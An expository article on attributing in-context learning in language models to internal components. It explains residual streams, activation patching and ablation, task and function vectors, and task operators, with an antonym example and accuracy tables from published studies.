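# Task vectors and sparse attention: attributing a language model's behaviour to its internal components

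## What it means to attribute a behaviour to part of a model

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers with billions of numerical weights learned during training. Attribution is the attempt to identify which parts of such a model are responsible for a given behaviour. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs.

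One small task can serve as the example throughout. The prompt is

`hot → cold, big → small, clean →`

and a capable model continues with *dirty*. The prompt contains no instruction to produce opposites. Two examples were enough, and the model's weights did not change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call a prompt with examples a few-shot prompt; the bare query `clean →` is a zero-shot prompt. Somewhere between the examples and the last arrow, the model's computation came to depend on the rule "give the opposite". Attribution asks where.

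### The residual stream and the attention heads

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, typically a few thousand numbers long. It begins as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of describing the architecture. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the stream at the last token obeys

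`h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l + Σ_j a_lj`

Here `h_l` is the stream after layer l, and `a_lj` is the output of attention head j in that layer. `m_l` is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Applied across all layers, the equation gives a final stream equal to the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs.

A last matrix turns the final stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix is linear, so the score for *dirty* splits into contributions from each head and each MLP (up to a normalisation step, which for a given prompt is roughly a rescaling). That is a large part of why attribution is feasible in transformers. But these contributions leave out any indirect effect a head has through later layers that use its output.

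Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Whatever the stream at the last arrow contains about *hot* and *cold* came through them. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Todd and colleagues studied, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in all. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as a weighted sum over the positions up to and including i:

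`Σ_(j≤i) α_ij · x_j W_V W_O`

The vector `x_j` is the stream at position j as it enters the layer, and `W_V` and `W_O` are learned matrices that project it into what the head writes. The attention weights `α_ij` are positive and sum to one. The head computes them by taking the dot product of a query vector at position i with a key vector at each position j, dividing by a constant, and applying a softmax.

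A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its value vectors `x_j W_V`, projected back through `W_O`, separately determine what information it carries from them. In GPT-J, the heads that Todd and colleagues found most influential attend mainly to the example answers, which in the antonym prompt would be *cold* and *small*. That pattern doesn't show what information the heads carry from those positions. One head might copy the word *cold*, while another with an identical pattern might carry something closer to "this word is the opposite of the one before", since by the middle layers the stream at *cold* can already hold information from *hot*. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights also leave out the magnitude of the projected values, so a head that puts most of its weight on a position with a tiny projected value writes almost nothing.

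An attention edge is one head's link from one position to another. If each word, arrow and comma counts as one token, the antonym prompt has ten tokens, which gives 55 edges per head and 24,640 across GPT-J. The softmax never produces an exact zero, so strictly speaking all of them are in use.

### Patching, injection and ablation

To find out what a component does, researchers change it and watch the output. Most experiments compare a clean prompt, whose examples are intact, with a corrupted prompt, which differs in some way that matters to the task. (The term "clean" is unrelated to the query word *clean*.) Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers, so the example would become `hot → small, big → cold, clean →`. This keeps the vocabulary and format but removes the rule, making *dirty* a less likely output.

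Activation patching copies an activation from one run into the other. The researcher runs the clean prompt, saves the output of one head, runs the corrupted prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own, and lets the later layers recompute. If *dirty* recovers, the head's output contained something the shuffling had destroyed. The researcher can also copy from the corrupted run into the clean one to see whether *dirty* fails. Path patching, a finer variant, replaces the activation only along the connection between two components.

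Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Some components may recognise the arrow format or steer the output towards single English words. They behave the same way in both runs, so patching misses them even if the model could not answer without them.

Injection means adding a vector to the residual stream, or writing one into it, while the model runs. Todd and colleagues averaged the stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the stream at layer 12 of GPT-J as it processed zero-shot prompts with unseen words. The model gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. A task vector is a vector that makes the model perform a task when injected. A function vector is a task vector formed by summing the outputs of selected attention heads. Heads are usually selected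 by their average indirect effect, which is the mean gain in the right answer's probability when one head's output is inserted while the model processes corrupted prompts.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning inside the network. Zero ablation can also push the model into states it never normally enters, in which case the resulting damage may be weak evidence of what the component usually does. The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over antonym prompts alone preserves a head's "opposite" signal, because those prompts all share it, while an average over many different tasks would mostly remove it.

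### Measuring the change

Accuracy, the share of queries where the top-ranked token is correct, is the easiest measure to understand but often the worst for locating components. It changes only when the correct token gains or loses the top rank. A head that supplies a third of the change needed therefore looks useless, while the head that completes the change looks like the whole mechanism. Probability is continuous but not linear in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

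They trust the logit difference most, which is the score for the correct token minus the score for a wrong one, such as *dirty* minus *tidy*. Components' contributions to it add up much as they do in the residual stream. But it can mislead, because a corrupted run often favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately lowers that answer's score and looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two scores separately guards against this mistake.

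A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. It is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of e, about 2.7. In a standard test prompt for indirect object identification, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the right continuation is *Mary*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 for prompts of this kind, or odds of roughly 33 to 1. Researchers also measure a model's general prediction loss in nats per token. A rise of 0.1 means the probability the model gives to the actual next token has fallen by about a tenth.

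*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared different measures and ways of corrupting the prompt in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could change the interpretation of the results.

### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in activation space that are active on few inputs and that people can often interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns features by reconstructing an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. A transcoder is similar but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

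Transcoders make it possible to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on one prompt and whose edges are their linear effects on one another and on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the most common version computes an edge. It scales the source feature's output direction by the feature's activation, carries the result forward through the residual stream and the attention heads, and measures how far it lies along the direction that the target feature reads. The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph of the antonym prompt could show that something passed from *cold* to the last arrow, but not why a head attended to *cold*. The graph may also miss part of the real computation, because the transcoder only approximates the MLP.

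### Readable, sufficient and necessary

Suppose an experiment singles out one head on the antonym prompt. "This head carries the task" could then mean any of the following:

- Information about the task is present in the head's output, and an observer can read it off. The test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations.
- Adding the head's output is enough to produce antonyms where the model otherwise would not. The test is injection, or patching from the clean run into the corrupted one.
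- The model needs the head when it answers the few-shot prompt in the ordinary way. The test is ablation, or patching from the corrupted run into the clean one.

Papers easily conflate these kinds of claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", so the figure reflects loose wording at least as much as faulty inference.

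Readability is the weakest of the three. A probe can succeed on information that no later layer uses, or on something that merely correlates with the target. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Probes separated the two classes almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on, but adding the probe's direction to the residual stream had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The larger models' answers started out near chance, so the early probes probably detected something about the prompt that the models had not yet learned to use. Xun deliberately edited only one direction at one site, and a stronger intervention might have had a larger effect.

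Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used sparse-autoencoder features to study the gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. For a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B, they separated the features that only the probe relied on from those that the model's own computation also used. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating the same number of probe-only features flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

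Injecting a task vector can also work when the answer cannot be decoded from the model's activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built task vectors for 12 tasks in 6 models by subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. Nadaf then tried to decode the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer. Accuracy above 10% counted as success for both methods. In 10 of the 72 cases, injection worked but the lens failed at every layer, while in 3 the lens worked but injection failed. A nonlinear probe found the information in 5 of the 10, so in those cases it was present but the lens could not detect it.

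Xun and Nadaf used different kinds of directions in their experiments, which is why their tallies look contradictory. Xun used the direction a classifier had learned. Nadaf used the difference that examples make to the activations, and searched for the best layer and strength. How a direction is obtained seems to matter more than how well it can be read.

Showing that a component is sufficient to produce a behaviour does not show how the model normally produces it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains a counterexample due to Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combines two parts. One part tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other can change the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction transfers the concept's signal into the inactive part. The answer then changes as predicted, but through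 a pathway that the model did not use before the experiment. The same may be true when injecting an antonym vector successfully makes a model produce antonyms.

Tests of necessity go wrong mostly because of redundancy. Suppose two heads each carry the "opposite" rule and either is enough. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings *dirty* back, but removing one from the clean run changes nothing. Now suppose a later component needs the rule from one head and the query word from another, and the corrupted prompt spoils both. Restoring only one head achieves nothing, while removing either breaks the answer. These two cases, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with OR and AND gates, are the main reason to run patches in both directions.

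Real models have backup components, some of which become active only when the main component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed less than a third of the component's real contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups by removing the main attention heads first and then ranking the others by how much their importance has grown. In GPT-2 small, on the *John and Mary* task, this ranking placed a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

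Researchers disagree about how much an ablation can prove. Heimersheim and Nanda treat patching from the corrupted run into the clean one as a test of necessity. Joshi and colleagues hold that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which an average over prompts cannot settle, though they also recommend patching in both directions as a practical step. It is safer to claim only that a component is necessary on average, for the prompts tested and the kind of removal used. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit, the set of components and edges credited with a behaviour, is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

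### Two names with a second meaning

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) acknowledge in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that they borrowed the term "task vector" from Ilharco and colleagues, who used it for a direction in weight space, calculated as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding that vector to the weights changes the model for every later prompt, whereas the activation-space task vector that Hendel and colleagues study leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the run it is inserted into.

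"Sparse attention" usually refers to a way of saving time. Ordinary attention compares each position with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and engineers skip most of the comparisons to make long inputs practical. Interpretability researchers use sparsity to reduce the number of edges they have to examine, and some retrain models with gates that shut edges off. An edge with a weight of exactly zero carries no information, so anyone tracing the antonym rule can remove it from the list of 24,640 edges.

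## Extracting a task vector from the residual stream

Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model answering an ordinary few-shot prompt first condenses the examples into one vector that represents the rule, and then applies the rule to the query. With S for the examples, x for the query and T for the whole model, they write this as

`T([S, x]) = f(x; θ)`, where `θ = A(S)`

A is the part of the computation that turns the examples S into a task vector θ, and f is the part that applies θ to the query x. In the antonym prompt, S is `hot → cold, big → small`, x is *clean*, and θ would represent "give the opposite".

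The equation requires that A not use the query and that f use the examples only through θ. A transformer's architecture doesn't guarantee either condition, because the last arrow can attend to both the examples and the query at every layer. Hendel and colleagues supposed that the first L layers compute θ in the residual stream at the last arrow, and that the layers above L apply it.

### The procedure

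1. Write a prompt with the examples and a dummy query, which is a word of the right kind that has no role in the test: `hot → cold, big → small, tall →`.
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This saved vector is θ.
3. Start a separate run that contains only the real query, `clean →`.
4. At layer L of this run, overwrite the stream at the arrow with θ, let the remaining layers finish, and read the output.
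5. Repeat for other values of L, and keep the value that gives the highest accuracy on a development set, a group of queries reserved for this choice.

The dummy query keeps the answer out of the vector. If the first prompt ended in `clean →`, the early layers could already have written something about *clean*, or even *dirty*, into the stream at the arrow. Copying that stream would then transfer part of the answer along with the rule. With *tall* as the dummy, any query-specific information points towards *short*, which doesn't help the model answer *clean*. Hendel and colleagues tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query instead, but this performed poorly.

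The separate run keeps the examples out of f. If they stayed in the prompt, the later layers could attend to them directly, and a correct answer would be little evidence about θ. In a run on `clean →` alone, information about the examples can reach the output only through θ.

Overwriting also erases any information about *clean* that the arrow's stream held from the first L layers, so the later layers have to retrieve the word again from its own position. This suggests that the choice of L matters so much because the model hasn't yet condensed the examples at an early layer, while too few layers remain after a late one to retrieve the query and apply the rule. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, despite their differences in size and depth.

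### How much of the behaviour the vector recovers

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks covered operations on letters and lists, translation, word forms and antonyms, and factual knowledge, and every answer was a single token. On average the injected vector retained 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the bare query reached only 10–20%. The averages hide a good deal of variation, as a few of the accuracies from Hendel and colleagues show:

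| Model | Task | Query only | Task vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 13B | Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 30B | First item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-J | To lowercase | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B | English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

The vector does nearly as well as the examples on antonyms and slightly better on the next-letter task. It loses more than half of the accuracy on the lowercase task in GPT-J and about two thirds of the accuracy on translation in the smallest Pythia model. Naming the first item of a list barely tests the vector in LLaMA 30B, because the model does this without examples.

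The vectors were also fairly stable. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying both the examples and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks.

These results show only that θ is sufficient for the model to perform the task. To test whether the model also relies on θ when the examples are present, Hendel and colleagues gave it examples of one task and injected the vector of another. With examples of "next letter", the model normally had an accuracy of 0.92. After they injected the vector for "to uppercase", it gave the uppercase letter with an accuracy of 0.77. With examples of "last item", it normally scored 0.95, and after they injected the vector for "first item", it gave the first item with an accuracy of 0.78. With examples of putting verbs into the past tense, it normally scored 0.96, and after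 they injected the gerund vector, it gave the gerund with an accuracy of 0.95.

The list pair is the weakest evidence of the three. Without examples, LLaMA 7B already names the first item 87% of the time, so any vector that removed the "last item" task might have had much the same effect. The model has no such default on the uppercase and gerund tasks, where its accuracy without examples is zero.

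*Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports a result for Llama-3.2-3B that is hard to reconcile with this. With examples still in the prompt, replacing the activation at a single position never transferred the task at any of the model's 28 layers, although a probe identified the task perfectly at those positions. Replacing the activations at the output tokens of all the examples at once transferred it up to 96% of the time. The two experiments used different models, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, we can't safely assume that a vector at the last arrow generally overrides the examples.

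### When a single vector forms

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and on Qwen3 models. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors improved as the prompt gained examples, roughly in step with few-shot accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a short list. The Gemma models got better at counting with more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track more intermediate state than it condenses at one position, though injection may instead fail to restart a process that the vector does represent.

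The vector also forms only at certain positions in the prompt. The prompts used a question-and-answer format, and the colon just before an answer carried a vector that worked. Most of the other formatting tokens did not, even though a probe could reliably identify the task from them.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems to find out what makes a single task vector form. In the main problem, each prompt had its own hidden weights w, the examples were pairs of an input x and an output `y = wᵀx`, and the model had to predict y for a new x. A three-layer model learned to do this from examples. Injecting a vector extracted from this model, with no examples in the prompt, gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The error was lower when the model was given the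 examples instead.

Yang and colleagues found task vectors only when each output followed its input directly and the prompt opened with a special token where the vector could be injected. When they put a separator between input and output, like the arrow in `hot → cold`, they found no sign of a task vector. They suspect that a pretrained language model relies on the arrow's learned meaning to summarise the task at that token, whereas in a small model trained on fixed positions the separator is just an extra slot.

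The task vector was most distinct in models of moderate depth, and around the point where further examples stopped improving the predictions. With more layers or more examples, the task information spread out. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper network can solve the regression from scratch in one pass and so relies less on a stored summary. The best layer for extracting the vector also depended on the problem. It was the second of three for linear regression, and the third of six when the output was the sine of `wᵀx`.

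In an eight-layer model trained the ordinary way, injected vectors performed near chance. Yang and colleagues then added a second term to the training loss, which penalised the model's errors when it answered a query with no examples but with the vector from a chosen layer injected. With this term, injection matched few-shot performance, as long as the chosen layer was in the middle of the network or later. The extra term did not reduce few-shot performance, and it made the models more robust to some changes, such as a switch of rule partway through the prompt. A model can therefore learn in context without forming a compact task vector, even when it has the capacity to form one.

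### A task vector as one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector functions as a single example blended from all the examples in the original prompt. They first called this the linear combination conjecture, but in the paper's version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they refer to "representative demonstrations" instead.

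The derivation uses a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Each prompt has a hidden matrix W, and the examples satisfy `y_i = W x_i`. Every example takes up three tokens: the input, a blank in place of the arrow, and the output. Dong and colleagues proved that training has stationary points (settings where the gradient of the loss vanishes) at which the first layer does two useful things. It joins each `x_i` with its `y_i`, and it writes a weighted sum of all the examples at each arrow. If the columns of X and Y are the inputs and outputs, and β is the list of weights, then up to scaling the arrow's vector contains

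`(Xβ, Yβ)`

The task vector has the same form as an example, with Xβ as its input and Yβ as its output. Injecting it next to a new query creates a prompt with one example.

One example limits what the model can infer. From a full prompt, the best single attention layer of this kind estimates W as something proportional to `Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ`. The rank of this matrix, meaning the number of independent directions its outputs can span, grows with the number of examples. From the injected vector the estimate is

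`W′ ∝ (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ`

which has rank one, so every output is a multiple of Yβ.

Dong and colleagues looked for tasks that a rank-one matrix cannot perform, and chose two-way mappings. In a prompt such as `a → A, B → b, c → C, D →`, the model must switch the case of the query letter. The matrix would have to send x to y and y to x. Since all its outputs lie on one line, y must be a multiple of x, say cx. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and has to give x back, so c is 1 or −1, and the matrix can only copy x or negate it.

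Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples. Accuracy on converting to uppercase was 1.00 with examples and 0.91 with the task vector, and on converting to lowercase it was 1.00 and 0.99. On the mixed task, accuracy was still 1.00 with examples but fell to 0.55 with the vector. The model named the right letter but got the case right about half the time. For verbs and their gerunds, accuracy on the mixed task was 0.80 with examples and 0.41 with the vector. The exceptions were copying (1.00 and 0.98) and antonyms (0.83 and 0.73), which they treat as the cases c = 1 and c = −1.

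The failure on mixed tasks is clear, but the rank-one explanation is less certain. A rank-one matrix alone should also fail at the one-way tasks, because the 26 uppercase letters are not multiples of a single vector, yet the real task vector scored 0.91 on those tasks. The model's other layers evidently supply much of the mapping. A simpler explanation, which also fits the exceptions, is that one vector may be able to select a familiar rule but not express a condition for choosing between two. The mixed letter task combines two familiar rules with such a condition, whereas copying and antonyms each involve one familiar rule that works in both directions.

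More direct evidence on the blending comes from gradient-weighted attention maps of Llama-7B, which show that the last arrow draws on the outputs of all the examples just before layer 13, the best layer for injection. Altering the examples one at a time changed the extracted vector by amounts that followed the weights Dong and colleagues had predicted, which were larger for later examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* likewise finds that each example contributes a roughly additive signal and that clearer examples get more weight.

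In the simplified transformers, an injected vector performed about as well as one ordinary example. In Llama-13B, it usually performed better. Vectors made from ten examples reached 85% on linguistic tasks and 74% on translation, compared with 56% and 58% for a single real example in the prompt. On factual knowledge, the two were about equal, at 69% and 70%.

The conjecture also suggests that supplying more of these blended examples would help. Dong and colleagues replaced the stream at every arrow of a few-shot prompt with a separately extracted task vector. With four examples in the prompt, average accuracy was 81.5% with no injected vector, 84.7% with one, and 85.6% with one at every arrow. On the mixed tasks, accuracy was 67.2%, 70.4% and 72.5% respectively, so most of the difficulty remained.

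### Task operators

A task vector as described so far is the same for every query. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an operation on the output of each attention head, derived by splitting the head's weighted sum into two parts.

Take one head at one position, with attention weights `α_i` and value vectors `v_i`. Let b be the part of the sum that comes from the examples, `b = Σ α_i v_i` over their tokens. The weights on all the other tokens add up to some number w between 0 and 1. Let u′ be the output the head would have if the examples were masked, so that the weights on the remaining tokens were scaled up to sum to one. Then the head's full output is

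`u = w·u′ + b`

This is exact for any single input. The examples multiply what the head would otherwise have written by w, which shrinks it, and then add b. Because the head's original output depends on the query, the same w and b have different effects on different queries.

To extract an operator, Xiong and colleagues run prompts that combine eight examples with a set of unlabelled queries, record w and b for each head, and average them over the queries. They keep separate averages for the fixed words of the prompt template, the content of the query and the tokens of the answer. At test time the prompt has no examples, and the operator rescales and shifts each head's output at the matching positions. The averaged operator is only an approximation, but it recovered far more than a task vector on the harder tasks. These are the accuracies Xiong and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

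| Task | No examples | Task vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 9.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 19.0 | 26.0 | 50.6 | 61.2 |

Another kind of fixed vector did better than these task vectors. A function vector, which sums the outputs of selected attention heads, reached 57% on the task of removing duplicates.

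The operator differs from the task vector in that it depends on the query and acts at many more places. Xiong and colleagues partly separated the effects of these two differences on Qwen3-4B. For translation, an operator restricted to the template positions did as well as the full one, at 67%, while a task vector reached 44%. For reversal, the restricted operator reached 8% and the full one 39%, so most of the gain there came from acting on the words of the query and the answer. They also tested the scaling and the added vector separately at the template positions. Each alone gave 0% on translation, word forms and the sequence tasks. On school mathematics, scaling alone did as well as both together, which suggests that the added vector contributes little there.

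The operator is more accurate but gives a less compact attribution, because it consists of scaling factors and vectors for every head in every layer and for several kinds of position. To find out which of them matter, Xiong and colleagues switched the operator off at one combination of layer and position at a time. In Llama3.1-8B, conversion to uppercase depended on a few layers at the template tokens, reversal depended on positions across the template and the query, and removing duplicates depended mainly on the answer positions.

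Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, use a simpler method to make the vector depend on the query. They fit one linear map that takes the model's final state on a query without examples and estimates how examples would have shifted that state. This improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods on eight classification benchmarks and five models.

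### Signs of a bad extraction

A good vector can score poorly if it is injected at the wrong layer, so a low score at one layer means little until researchers have tried the others. The best layer varies between tasks, and choosing it using the same queries that provide the final score would inflate that score. Li and colleagues chose the layer using 50 queries and held out the rest for the final score. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) treats the search for a layer as a weakness and avoids it by adding two trained vectors to the input embeddings. But vectors trained to perform a task need not resemble anything the model forms from examples.

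A vector can also produce accurate answers without closely matching the effect of the examples. Kwon and colleagues compare all the model's answer probabilities under the examples with those under the vector, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This comparison doesn't require correct labels. Across four extraction methods, smaller divergence was associated with higher accuracy, and most correlations exceeded 0.6 in absolute value.

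Answers of several tokens need a separate test because a vector injected once, at the last prompt token, has to influence every token that follows. Li and colleagues found that such vectors could support longer outputs, but that their influence faded across independent subtasks, such as giving the antonyms of three words in turn. Scoring only the first token would miss this. The operator results are consistent with this finding. On Qwen3-4B, leaving out the answer positions cut accuracy at removing duplicates from 17% to 2%.

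Omitting the dummy query can change what an experiment measures. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, copied the final token's residual stream from a prompt with intact examples into one with shuffled examples, keeping the query the same. In Llama-3-8B, this had almost no effect up to layer 14 and a strong effect only after layer 21. At layer 30, copying 73 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and copying all the others restored none. But because layer 30 is so late in the network and both runs used the same query, the 73 dimensions may carry the answer itself, or much of it, as well as the rule.

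Even with a dummy query, the vector can retain information about the query word. Yang and colleagues found that task vectors in their small models were often entangled with the query. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a common precaution, which is to average the stream at the arrow over many prompts so that no single query dominates. Injecting a few of the vectors separately before averaging them is also a useful check. If a vector extracted with *tall* makes the model answer `clean →` with *short*, the vector contains the dummy's answer as well as the rule.

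## Choosing the attention heads that carry the task

An average of the residual stream over many prompts contains everything the prompts have in common, including the arrow format and the fact that a single word comes next. Todd and colleagues wanted a vector with less of this format information. Only attention heads bring in information from the examples, so they picked the heads whose outputs matter most to the answer and summed only those outputs. On zero-shot prompts for six tasks, adding the average stream gave GPT-J an accuracy of 9.5%, while adding the summed head outputs gave 57.5%.

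### The indirect effect of a head

To score a head h on a task t, Todd and colleagues begin with its average output at the last token of clean prompts:

`ā_h^t = (1/|P_t|) Σ_(p∈P_t) a_h(p)`

`P_t` is a set of 100 prompts with ten examples each, all of which the model answers correctly.

The next step uses a corrupted prompt p̃, whose example answers are in shuffled order. The model processes it twice, once untouched and once with the average in place of the head's own output. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer y:

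`CIE(h, p̃) = f(p̃ | a_h := ā_h^t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]`

Here `f(p̃)[y]` is the probability that the model gives to y after the prompt p̃. Averaging over the corrupted prompts for each task, and then over all the tasks in a set T, gives the average indirect effect (AIE):

`AIE(h) = (1/|T|) Σ_(t∈T) (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_(p̃∈P̃_t) CIE(h, p̃)`

Todd and colleagues used 25 corrupted prompts per task. For GPT-J, the set T had 18 tasks, and on each the model did better with ten examples than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

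The following numbers are invented, to show the calculation for a model with three heads, two tasks and two corrupted prompts per task. On the first antonym prompt, *dirty* has a probability of 0.20, and patching in head A's average output raises it to 0.35, so the CIE is 0.15. On the second antonym prompt, the right answer goes from 0.30 to 0.35, a CIE of 0.05. Head A's mean for antonyms is 0.10. On two prompts that ask for a country's capital, its effects are 0.04 and 0.00, with a mean of 0.02. Its AIE is therefore (0.10 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.06. Suppose the same procedure gives these results for all three heads:

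| Head (invented numbers) | Antonyms | Capitals | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A researcher who keeps the top two heads would select A and B. Ranking the heads on antonyms alone would have selected A and C, and ranking them on capitals alone would have selected B and C.

The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on clean prompts for that task, where 𝒜 is the selected set:

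`v_t = Σ_(h∈𝒜) ā_h^t`

If the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the average outputs on antonym prompts were (0.5, −0.2) for head A and (0.1, 0.4) for head B, the antonym vector would be their sum, (0.6, 0.2). The capitals vector would be the sum of the same two heads' average outputs on capitals prompts. The sum is unweighted, so head B's output is included in full in the antonym vector even though patching head B had no effect on the antonym task.

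The highest average indirect effect (AIE) of any head was about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Patching the best head in GPT-J therefore raised the right answer's probability by about five percentage points on average. Most heads have almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the distribution of AIE scores peaks at zero and has a long right tail.

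### How well function vectors work

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads, because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at around that number. They scaled the number roughly with model size: 20 of 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B, 50 of 1,600 in Llama 2 13B, 50 of 2,816 in GPT-NeoX and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The top heads are mostly in the early-middle or middle layers. The ten in GPT-J attend mainly to the example answers, but on repeated random text only three of them also act as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

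To test a vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 in GPT-J). The six tasks were antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
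| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

On 34 further tasks, GPT-J with the vector reached 80.4% when the examples' answers were shuffled and 46.1% when there were no examples. Llama 2 70B reached 93.0% and 74.2%, respectively.

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot performance the vector recovers. On a task the model does badly, they are higher than accuracy on all queries would be. When Todd and colleagues removed this filter in GPT-J, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and hardly changed on the others.

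The shuffled-answer columns are a weaker test than they seem, because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of word that should come next. GPT-J gets 39.1% right from that alone. When the prompt has no examples, the vector has to supply all the information about the task, and its accuracy varies widely between tasks. In one set of runs on GPT-J, it reached 83% on capitals, 48% on antonyms and 20% on the past tense. It had little effect on synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport.

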